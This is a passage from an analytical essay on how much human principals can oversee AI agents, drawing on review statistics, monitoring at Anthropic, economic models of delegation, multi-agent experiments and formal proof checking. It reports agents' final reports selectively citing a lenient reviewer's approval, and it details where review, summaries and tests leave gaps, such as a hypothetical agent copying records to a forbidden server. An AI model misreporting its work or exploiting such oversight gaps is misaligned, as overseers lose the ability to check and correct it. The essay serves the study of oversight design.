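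Studies of other settings also find limited review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines, although their reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive. According to the paper, habit under a growing workload is a likelier explanation than reviewers learning that the agents' work was good, partly because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI help had received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. This figure does not show how carefully the contributors had read the code themselves.

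Anthropic runs the largest deployment with published figures. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. It analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. Reviewing that month's decisions for one second each would take about 1,700 people working full time, and reviewing them for 10 minutes each would take a million. Most of these decisions must be trivial, so nobody would want to check them all. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and pass about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000, to humans. Staff also see some of the work they assign.

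*Command in War* (1985), by the military historian Martin van Creveld, describes a human precedent for good communications and an overloaded centre. American forces in Vietnam used radios, helicopters and computers to send headquarters far more information than earlier armies could. Van Creveld argues that headquarters kept asking for more, until the volume of reports clogged the system and slowed decisions. Senior officers could also hover above a firefight and question the company commander below, who then had to deal with them as well as the enemy. Better communications certainly did not give commanders more time to think, though this account is one historian's reading of one war.

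### Bad interfaces, convenience or a real limit

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still deny that they show a limit on how much people can take in. On this view, people click through prompts because the prompts are badly designed, and firms cut back on review because it is expensive. The figures would then reflect what people and firms find convenient, and a firm that cared enough could keep its people informed.

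Much of this is right. The same Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so people evidently do decide when they are given something worth deciding. Mitchell and colleagues, who think present oversight tools are poorly designed, recommend deliberate pauses at important points, displays that help overseers recover their understanding of the work, and rotating people before they tire. These measures would not help if the only barrier were the speed of the human brain.

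The company that He and colleagues studied is an even better example for the sceptic, because three commented reviews a month is far below anyone's capacity. In April 2026 the average active developer there wrote about 44 pull requests. Reviewing that many at 10 minutes each would have taken each developer a little over seven hours a month. Careful reviews lasting an hour would have taken about a quarter of their working time, which is a lot but not impossible. Anthropic could likewise have people spend 10 minutes on every flagged transcript if it employed about 420 full-time reviewers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* makes the similar point that the number of agents one person can oversee depends partly on how much a firm values reliability compared with cost.

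But better interfaces also have limits. A person approves a plan before the agent has encountered most of the details. If the billing manager approves a migration plan on Monday, the plan might include a rule for undocumented terms, but it can't list a discount that the agent finds on Wednesday. To catch that discount, the manager has to either check the work as it proceeds or rely on something that picks out what deserves attention. An interface can make 375,000 words easier to search and navigate, but any shorter version still depends on whoever chose what to leave out. Automated tests spare the manager some of the reading, but somebody has to know what to test for.

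The firm could also slow the agent down. To match one person's reading speed, the agent would have to write at about a ninth of the assumed 50 tokens a second, and that person could do no other work. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a less strict limit, in which a failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work until the staff responsible understand it. The firm would lose some speed when audits failed, but it could detect that its staff had lost track of the work by auditing a random sample instead of reading everything. If a quarter of all pieces of work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, though at a failure rate of 5% it takes 90.

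So nobody could take in all of Anthropic's billion decisions, but a person could take in every decision in a single billing project. Between these extremes, "infeasible" usually means that human attention would cost the firm more than it expects to gain. That can still be a good reason to delegate, but it is stronger for some decisions than for others. If the manager keeps only the 40 most important choices, they take less than seven hours at 10 minutes each, or one working week at an hour each. Lack of time is therefore a good reason to leave the other 360 to the agent, but not these 40 if somebody can identify them.

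## The case for bringing the agent's knowledge to a central decider

The limits on reading and attention in the billing case are human limits. The firm could therefore keep decisions at the centre by giving them to a supervising model, which could read the agent's 500,000 tokens about as fast as the agent did.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make this argument about firms and whole economies. They distinguish two obstacles to central control, transmitting knowledge and processing it, and expect AI to weaken both.

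### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

The model has a headquarters and several local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. Contracts can't cover everything, so whoever owns an asset, such as a café and its ovens, decides how to use it in cases the contract doesn't cover. Everyone also puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value, which pays each party according to what it adds to the groups it could join. The better arrangement creates more value, given the effort people choose to make under it.

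Suppose at first that headquarters has the knowledge it needs. Running the cafés together makes effort more valuable, because choices about suppliers or menus in one affect the others. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures this gain, so λ = 1.5 means that effort is worth 50% more under joint direction. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's effort that the manager could still realise without headquarters. It counts against central ownership, because a manager with a high α has more reason to work hard as an owner. With two managers, central ownership is better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α.

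Now suppose that a manager can't pass on what they know about the neighbourhood, and that the ovens are useless without that knowledge. If headquarters takes ownership of the ovens, the manager has less reason to try hard, and headquarters has no more reason than before, because it can't use the ovens without the manager. Local ownership is then always better, which is Hayek's conclusion.

AI changes this by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to software that digitises old records, systems that learn a skill from recordings of experts at work, and patterns in data that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper used to know better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now learn such things from sales data. Once the knowledge can move to headquarters, the gains from coordination again favour making decisions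 there.

Headquarters still has to process what it receives. If there are *N* local units and headquarters can process only *K* of them, central control is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) · (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Central control multiplies the value of effort by λ in the *K* units that headquarters processes, but loses the value of working with headquarters in the rest. Local control keeps the ordinary value in all *N* units and gives managers stronger incentives, which the α term represents. With 20 cafés and α = 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.22. For central control to do better, λ has to exceed about 4.9 if headquarters can process five cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can process all 20.

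This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central control can still be better when λ falls short of it. It also assumes that the managers are alike and that coordination helps every combination of cafés equally. More importantly, it assumes that headquarters owns either all the cafés or none. A real headquarters that could process five cafés might run those five and leave the other 15 alone, and would presumably need a gain much smaller than 4.9 to justify this. The best arrangement in the billing case also divided the choices, with the manager taking 40 and the agent 360.

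### From café managers to AI agents

The local deciders in this model are human managers, so applying it to AI agents is an inference. In some respects the argument suits agents better than managers. The billing agent's inputs are files and its actions are commands, so the firm can log both and pass the log to a supervising AI model. The agent's judgement that the discount looks deliberate also comes from a trained model, which the firm can run again.

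The argument about incentives mostly no longer applies either, because the agent has no business of its own to fall back on. With α = 0, the condition becomes λ > *N*/*K*, so a supervising model that could process every project would be the better decider if coordination brought any gain.

But in the model, coordination is a reason to move decisions upward only when several agents are at work and their choices interact. In the billing project, one agent makes all 400 choices, so it can keep them consistent without help. If instead 20 agents are moving 20 regional billing systems, and the same customer has an undocumented discount in six of them, somebody should probably make one decision about that customer.

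With a single agent, the reason to bring in a supervising model has to be that it would decide better. The earlier model of limited absorption can show when. Suppose the supervising model absorbs *n* useful bits about each choice and has a bias of its own, *b*ₛ. Its expected loss is

*b*ₛ² + 1/(12·4ⁿ)

compared with *b*² for the agent. If the agent's bias is 0.1 and the supervising model's is 0.05, the supervising model does better with two useful bits (a loss of about 0.008 against 0.01) but worse with one (about 0.023). Once it has read everything that the agent has, the second term almost vanishes and only the two biases matter. A second copy of the same model with the same instructions would probably have the same bias, so the firm would pay for the reading twice and get the same decisions.

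Human limits therefore support letting a machine that has read the record decide, but they do not show that the machine should be the agent on the spot. Preferring that agent requires another reason, such as the extra work of having a second model read everything, or a lack of grounds for trusting the supervising model more than the agent.

### What cheaper communication did to human firms

Communication has already become much easier for human firms, and *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) studies how this affected local authority. It begins with the examples of ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador to a distant country could decide on war and peace because consulting the government at home was so difficult. Ambassadors now rarely make major decisions, while nurses can diagnose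 many complaints that used to need a doctor.

A firm can equip people to solve a problem themselves or have them ask somebody above. Communication technology makes asking easier, so managers make more of the decisions. Information technology makes it easier for people to find things out, so they can decide more for themselves.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing plants in the United States and Europe. Plant managers whose firms had an intranet, which the study counted as communication technology, had about a fifth of a standard deviation less autonomy over investment, hiring, new products and marketing. Managers had more autonomy, by about the same amount, if their firms had enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that gathers records of orders, stocks, production and finance into one system. Production workers also had more autonomy where they used design and manufacturing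 software, but their negative result for intranets was not statistically significant. These are correlations, but the results for plant managers became stronger when Bloom and colleagues used differences in adoption that firms had not chosen, such as those due to distance from Walldorf, the German home of the leading ERP supplier. Firms nearer Walldorf were more likely to have ERP.

The intranet result suggests that plant managers had some of their authority because communications were poor, as the first reason for mission command would predict. It is weaker evidence about local knowledge. In the theory that Bloom and colleagues use, the plant manager passes unusual problems up to headquarters, which has the expertise to solve them. The intranet makes the superior's knowledge easier to reach, but Hayek's doubt was about whether the subordinate's knowledge could ever reach the superior.

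The ERP result seems to conflict with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument. ERP recorded local facts, down to machine failures, in a system that people elsewhere in the firm could consult in real time. This is close to what they mean by making knowledge transferable, yet plant managers gained authority. One possible explanation, based on their own condition, is that ERP made the facts easier to transfer, but headquarters staff could still attend to only a few plants at once, so *K* stayed low. Walmart is a possible contrast. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, its systems gave headquarters live sales figures and automatically generated each store's replenishment orders, and central managers rather than store managers chose what each store would stock.

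An AI agent can look up the firm's policies in seconds, which favours letting it decide, but it can ask a supervising model just as quickly, which favours letting that model decide. Evidence from plants and intranets can't show which effect will be larger.

### Knowledge that moves outward

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mostly describe knowledge moving to headquarters. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their paper, Goldfarb objects that much tacit knowledge is already there. In a franchise, headquarters has the marketing and supply-chain skills, while the manual already specifies many local decisions. If AI makes the central knowledge transferable, a franchisee could use it to forecast demand and manage stock without the franchiser.

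The billing firm could likewise send the agent's log up to a supervising model, or send its contracts, price lists and sales correspondence down to the agent. The agent reads no faster than a supervising model, so making knowledge easier to transfer does not by itself favour either direction.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but reply that strong interdependence between decisions would still favour the centre. Goldfarb's answer is that coordination doesn't always need a central decider. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide small sellers with payments, logistics and analytics, and the sellers still make their own business decisions. In the same way, the firm could keep a shared list of rulings on undocumented discounts and let each of its 20 agents apply them. Agents would then have to recognise when a ruling fits, which takes some local knowledge, but nobody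 would have to read all 20 logs. (Goldfarb also expects AI to give individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have, and to spread quickly. Those points concern the balance of power in an economy more than how one principal should direct its own agents.)

### Knowledge that comes from acting

Acemoglu (2023) defends Hayek on different grounds, saying that Hayek was concerned as much with how people create information as with how they use it. Even if an AI did all of a market's data collection and computation, which he calls "a very big if", it would work only with information that already existed.

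Agents also create information. Suppose the billing agent runs a trial migration and 300 old invoices fail to load. The firm knows about the failures only because the agent chose to run the trial. A supervising model can still decide what to do with the invoices, since it can read the result a moment later. But the agent also has to choose what to try next at nearly every step. A supervising model that made all of those choices would be carrying out the migration itself, and the firm would only have replaced one person on the spot with another. Acemoglu's point is therefore a much stronger reason to let the agent decide how to investigate than to let it decide what to do with the findings.

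Acemoglu also objects that a well-informed centre may use its information badly. He writes that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible during a famine that killed five million people. A firm directing its own software is in a very different position and has every right to control its agents. But reading the firm's logs does not make a supervising model share the firm's aims, so the model may also use the information badly.

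### How much a supervising model can read

*K* is larger for a machine than for a person, but it is still limited. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the context windows of leading models at roughly 200,000 to one million tokens. The billing agent's material would overflow the smaller window and fill half of the larger one. Twenty such projects come to 10 million tokens, ten times what the larger window holds. If *K* were the number of whole projects that fit in the larger window, it would be two, and with α = 0 coordination would have to multiply the value of the work by more than ten.

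That is too strict, because there are ways around the window's limit. A supervising model can search the logs and retrieve only the passages it needs, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count such retrieval among the things that raise *K*. But the model will miss the line about the legal settlement if nothing prompts a search for it. The firm could also run 20 copies of the supervising model, one for each project. Each copy would have read only one project, so the copies would have to coordinate through reports, which leave out detail. The firm would then have a second local decider on each project and still no central one.

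Delay is a smaller obstacle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that signals take time to travel, which can favour local decisions in financial trading, drone combat and the operation of rovers on Mars. But the billing agent and its supervising model could run in the same data centre, leaving only the time the supervising model takes to answer. At 30 seconds a question, it would answer all 400 in three hours and 20 minutes, while the manager would need 67 hours.

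A firm may also have reasons not to collect everything in one place, such as limits on who may see customer records. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a compromise. During training, a central model reads the agents' full transcripts and tool logs and learns to spot patterns such as redundant reviews, which improves the agents' training. Once at work, each agent decides its cases using only its own part of the material, a short summary of what the others are doing and some recent history.

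### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have compared several ways of dividing information and authority among AI agents, mostly to find out which performs best on standard tasks. According to *InconLens* (2026), among the most common designs in practice is a central orchestrator, a model that assigns work to others and decides whether to continue, revise or stop.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. A single agent worked alone with its whole history in view. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directed other agents that did not talk to each other. In the decentralised design, the agents discussed the problem among themselves until they agreed. Average scores on five of the six sets of tasks were:

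| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

The type of task mattered far more than whether a group of agents was centralised. Several agents did much better than one agent at financial analysis, where one could read company filings while another followed the news. They did much worse than one agent at crafting objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. There they used up their budget on messages about a job that one agent could finish in three moves. The centralised and decentralised designs were never more than about five points apart in the table.

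Kim and colleagues also tested agents that worked in parallel without communicating, and these scored only 17% on the crafting tasks. By one measure, based on the agents' logs, they amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator that could check their work. This is limited evidence for central checking, because the measure did not significantly predict performance once the analysis included other features of coordination, and the groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent when failures were counted by whole tasks.

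The orchestrator in this experiment worked from the other agents' messages, so it was more like a manager who relies on reports than a supervising model with the full log. The single agent is closer to a decider that has read everything. The newest models in the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest. Extra agents tended to stop helping on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. If that pattern holds, splitting the work would become less useful as models improve.

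Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) test dispersed knowledge more directly in *The Collaboration Tax*. They gave one agent all the information for a puzzle, then gave two copies of the same model half each and let them talk. The 32 tasks were easy enough for one agent to solve alone, so any loss came from having to pool the halves. Across 11 models, the weakest lost roughly half their success rate. More capable models lost less, but even the best lost something.

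The link between the two agents was nearly perfect, and an agent could have sent its whole half in one message. The pairs failed because agents stated facts that neither had received, didn't ask for what they lacked, never put the two halves together, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these four faults recovered a substantial part of the loss. These results support giving a central decider the original records, because agents are often bad at telling each other what matters. They also suggest that this advantage of central decisions will shrink as models improve.

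Tran and Kiela (2026) reach a similar result in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. On questions that require combining several facts, a single agent matched or beat groups of agents with the same budget for thinking. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that passing information through a further step can lose some information about the original but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. They predict that groups become competitive when the single agent uses its context poorly, as a supervising model with 20 projects to follow could easily do.

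*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways of dividing work between a centralised system and a decentralised one, from entirely central to entirely decentralised. In five of six tests, some intermediate setting beat both extremes. This is weaker evidence for compromise than it sounds, because 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate. If all 15 were equally good, an intermediate one would still come first by chance in about five tests out of six. The tests were also standard reasoning problems, in which local knowledge plays little part.

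Research on robots shows how central planning can go wrong. *DynaHMRC* (2026) compares a team of robots that plan locally and coordinate occasionally with a team that follows one central planner. The local planners generally performed better, which the paper attributes partly to the central planner having to consider so much in a single pass. In one case, the central planner misjudged how far the task had progressed, and every robot stood idle while an object was still missing. A supervising model that mistook undocumented discounts for leftovers from old promotions could likewise drop them from all 20 billing systems. Leaving the decision with 20 agents would limit the damage only if they didn't all make the same mistake, and copies of one model might well all make it.

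## Whether a summary or a test can replace knowing the particulars

The manager could decide on the discount knowing only the relevant facts from what the agent has read, and a good report might fit those into a paragraph. A test might make even that paragraph unnecessary. If either works, the manager can decide just as well without knowing the rest of the billing system, and the argument from local knowledge is much weaker.

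### What a price leaves out

In Hayek's example, the price of tin leaves out nearly all the particulars of a shortage but still conveys the need to economise. Users can respond without knowing what made tin scarce, and Hayek thinks it very significant that the cause makes no difference to them. He compares producers who watch prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

This can be put more exactly. Let *x* be everything that is true of a case, *s*(*x*) the summary, and *a*(*x*) the best action. The summary is enough for the decision if there is a rule *g* such that

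*a*(*x*) = *g*(*s*(*x*))

for every case that might come up. In other words, two cases with the same summary never call for different actions. A closed mine and a new use for tin can produce the same price, and a manufacturer deciding how much tin to buy this week should respond to both in the same way. But a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory that will need tin for twenty years would want to know whether the mine is going to reopen. So the same summary can be enough for one decision and too little for another.

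Prices also have two advantages over an agent's report. Nobody has to choose what to put into a price, because it results from the trades of many people who each act on what they know. And as Galiani points out in *Why Prices Know More Than We Do*, even a price that overshoots can push buyers in the right direction, and they can adjust again when it changes. The manager makes only one choice about the discount, so a report that is roughly right may still lead to the wrong one.

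Hayek adds that condensing information would be useful even to a single mind that had all the data for a small economy. Such a mind would attach a number to each scarce resource and use these numbers to adjust when something changed, rather than work through every connection again. But each number has to reflect how much the resource matters to all the ends it serves, so whoever works it out has to know those ends. In a market, buyers show how much they want things by what they pay, but the billing agent has to infer what the firm cares about before it can decide what to report.

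### An accurate page without the decisive fact

Suppose the manager asks for one page on the whole migration. A page holds about 500 words, so the agent has to group most of the 400 choices. It gives the discount its own sentence, accurately reporting that one customer receives 15% off, that no contract or price list supports this, and that the new system leaves it out. But it doesn't mention the line in the old support log showing that the discount settled a legal dispute.

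Say the discount costs the firm 2,000 dollars a year, and breaking the settlement would cost 50,000. If the manager believes that one undocumented discount in 50 has a binding reason behind it, dropping it gains on average

0.98 × 2,000 − 0.02 × 50,000 = 960 dollars

so the manager sensibly approves, and in this case the firm loses 50,000. A manager who always learned the reason would drop only the discounts that nothing protected and would gain 1,960 on average. The missing fact is therefore worth 1,000 dollars for every discount of this kind. An expired promotion and a legal settlement produce the same sentence on the page but call for different actions, which is exactly the condition under which a summary is not enough.

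This could happen even if the agent didn't slant the report. In billing, "settlement" usually means paying an invoice, and an agent that read the word that way would have had no reason to mention the line. To include it, the agent has to recognise that the line explains the discount and that the firm would care. Jensen and Meckling point out that people often recognise the decisive fact only after a decision has gone wrong, and this applies to whoever writes the summary.

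The manager can reduce the risk by giving the agent better instructions. An instruction to list every change in what a named customer pays, with all the records that mention the reason, would probably have brought up the line. But it works because somebody thought of discounts beforehand, and the next surprise may concern something else. The agent can also link each sentence to the records behind it, with almost no extra work. That helps a manager who already suspects something is wrong, but one who has always thought the old system was full of leftovers will probably not follow the link. Galiani similarly warns students that if they ask an AI to summarise Hayek, they will get a polished version of what they already knew and mistake its fluency for understanding.

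### What goes missing between agents

Agents have the same difficulty when they report to each other. An orchestrator usually receives only short reports from the sub-agents it directs, not the files, searches and dead ends behind them. A sub-agent might read 50,000 tokens and return 1,000, which keeps the orchestrator's context window from filling up.

Losses can accumulate when information passes through a chain of reports. If each report keeps a particular detail nine times out of ten, the detail survives two reports 81% of the time and four reports 66% of the time. These figures assume that whether one report keeps the detail is independent of whether the others do. In practice, a detail that one model keeps will probably also be kept by another copy of the same model, so most of the loss may happen at the first report.

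In puzzle experiments by Sun and colleagues, even the best models did worse when two copies had to pool what they knew. This suggests that a single exchange can worsen performance.

A report can also contain the decisive fact without showing that it is decisive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had one question, six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. It could send its draft to a sub-agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers then asked original authors to review the agents' papers.

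The sub-agents never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and their reviews identified many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most damaging. In one case, an agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap", and the agent's own final review had made much the same objection. But that review listed the objection alongside many minor complaints, and the agent treated them all as about equally important. It added caveats and narrowed its claims when it should have reconsidered the whole approach.

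Both agents also mentioned in their final reports that one outside tool had recommended accepting early drafts. This was true, but the tool was the most lenient of the reviewers, and the others were far less favourable. A principal who read only that part of the report would have got the wrong impression. The full papers weren't much more helpful. The experts gave them one and two points out of four for clarity, and one expert could not quickly separate the important parts from the noise. Two papers are too few to show how often this happens, but the experts had spent months on the same questions, so unfamiliarity with the subject was not the problem.

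### Proofs that nobody has to read

Checking a result can require less of the principal than reading a summary, because the principal only has to learn whether the result meets some standard. The best tool for this is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small part of the software, the kernel, checks each proof by applying basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

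In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude. He published roughly 17 million lines of Lean. At one second a line, a person would need about 4,700 hours just to look at them all. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and said the next day that it had full confidence in the proof. People can therefore have good reason to believe the conclusion of a proof this long without absorbing it.

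Somebody still has to read the conclusion. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by and for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. People would discover this mistake when nobody could prove the statement, but they could miss a mistake that made the statement true and easier to prove.

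OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows how much this matters. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the model spent an average of about three hours of computing on most results. Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that it did.

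Reading the statement is often much less work than reading the proof, but it can still be substantial. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. With the checker, a reader can skip the other lines as well as the proof. Yet Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the checker accepted the proof, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

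A checked proof may also differ from the argument that a person reads. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding any valid Lean proof of a theorem already stated correctly in Lean from translating a whole text into Lean without changing its meaning. They prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in such a translation. They also found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but someone who wants to build on the written argument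 cannot rely on the Lean check, because it verified a different proof.

More than half of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean code to check their proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had Lean code, which is what one would hope if the check works, but they all failed because of the same error, so they count as a single case. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge how far to trust an unchecked proof, though it wouldn't affect a checked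 one.

Even if Lean, a proof checker, verified every result in a collection, it couldn't pick out the ones that matter, so readers would still have to. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a list of abstracts about 40 pages long, and that one mathematician told The Verge that just going through it was overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant.

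Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, raises a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has checked, but considers this basically an appeal to authority, and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That standard is reasonable for a mathematician who wants to understand a theorem, but a principal usually needs only good enough grounds to act. For example, a firm can send out its bills without anyone working through the rounding by hand.

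### Tests that compare the wrong things

Formal checking takes extra work, even for a machine. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model needed about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. For most software, nobody has written down exactly what the program should do, so there is no theorem to prove. Programmers instead run the program on examples and compare the results with what they expect.

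The billing firm has an unusually good source of expected results, because it can run last year's orders through both systems and compare the bills. If the agent has dropped the discount, the customer's bill goes up by about 18%, and the firm can see the increase even though nobody there knew the discount existed. Unlike a summary, this test doesn't depend on the agent to pick out what matters.

If the agent has copied the discount, though, the two bills match whether the discount came from a binding settlement or from a promotion that ended ten years ago. The test measures agreement with the old system, so it can't detect errors in the old system. The manager would have to decide separately whether the customer should still get 15% off.

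Writing tests that accept every correct program and no others is hard even for careful people. In the SWE-bench benchmark, AI systems try to fix real problems in open-source software, and their fixes are judged by running tests. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset that humans had validated, to make the results more reliable. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of the subset's problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, so a model could pass by remembering an answer.

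The 138 problems are 27.6% of the subset, so faulty tests affected at least 16% of it, even after human validation. The true share could be higher, because an audit of the problems that models fail is good at finding tests that are too strict but mostly misses tests that accept wrong solutions, which models tend to pass. A principal should worry more about these lenient tests, because they let mistakes through without anyone checking, whereas a test that is too strict leads the principal to spend some time investigating a false alarm.

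Tests of the final product also reveal little about how an agent produced it. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts an ordinary program, whose behaviour people mostly specify beforehand, with an agent that works out its own course of action as it goes. He argues that correctness for agents therefore has to cover behaviour as well as results. The billing agent might produce perfect bills but copy customer records, in the process, to a server where the firm isn't allowed to keep them. A comparison with last year's bills would not reveal the copying.

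### Research without an answer key

In open-ended research, people often can't specify the right result in advance, even roughly. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied passed most of the checks a machine could perform. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that could reproduce every result in their two papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their data. Both papers were still clearly rejected, with scores of two and one out of six.

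The problems were in choices that those checks didn't cover. The agents started with hypotheses much like the original authors', then abandoned the ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Anyone could have confirmed the reported results by running the code, but only someone who knew the subject would have seen that the experiments didn't answer the question. The experts who did see it had spent months on the same problems, and reviews of this depth take days.

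The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same faults when run on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models.

Another model might eventually do the experts' job, since the AI reviewers mostly rejected these papers too. But both papers were poor, so we can't tell from the study whether those reviewers have good judgement or would reject good papers as well. The firm would have to test a reviewing model on both good and bad work before relying on it.

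### When the principal can do without the particulars

A summary can replace the particulars if the principal can say beforehand which differences between cases would change the decision, and the agent reports all of those differences. A test can replace them if the principal can say what a right result looks like, and something other than the agent checks the result against the original material. In both cases, any missed mistakes must do little harm or be easy to reverse.

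Much of the billing project meets these conditions. The firm's contracts specify how to round the charge for part of a month, a short program can recalculate every such charge, and the firm can correct an error with a refund. For duplicate addresses, the manager can tell the agent to keep the one on the latest invoice and list the rest, and a mistake would only result in a returned letter. The manager can leave these choices to the agent without knowing the details or assuming that the agent has better judgement, because the check would work just as well on a careless agent.

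The discount meets the conditions only in part. Comparing the bills can show the manager the discount, but nobody can write a test for whether it should continue until they know why it exists. Learning why requires finding the line in the support log and recognising that "settlement" refers to a legal dispute. The manager can search the log for the customer's name, which might take ten minutes, or accept the agent's account.

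## Why private knowledge is also a reason to limit an agent's authority

A manager can't tell whether the agent's account of the discount is complete without reading the log, and delegation was meant to save the manager that work.

Some people see an agent's local knowledge as a reason to limit its authority more tightly rather than delegate more to it, because the more the agent knows that its principal doesn't, the less of its work the principal can check. Economic theory supports this view when the agent's aims differ enough from the principal's, and it gives a rough idea of how large the difference must be.

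### Signing off without deciding

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). In its model, an agent investigates possible projects and recommends one. The principal can also investigate, which takes time, and can always overrule the agent. But a principal who has learned nothing does best to approve the recommendation, because picking another project blindly could turn out much worse. The agent then has real authority without either of them breaking a rule, even though the principal keeps formal authority.

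The model also shows how little formal authority can be worth. Let *E* be the probability that the principal learns enough to choose well, and α the share of the best possible gain that the principal receives when the agent's favourite project goes ahead. If the agent always knows the projects, the right to overrule it adds

*E* · (1 − α)

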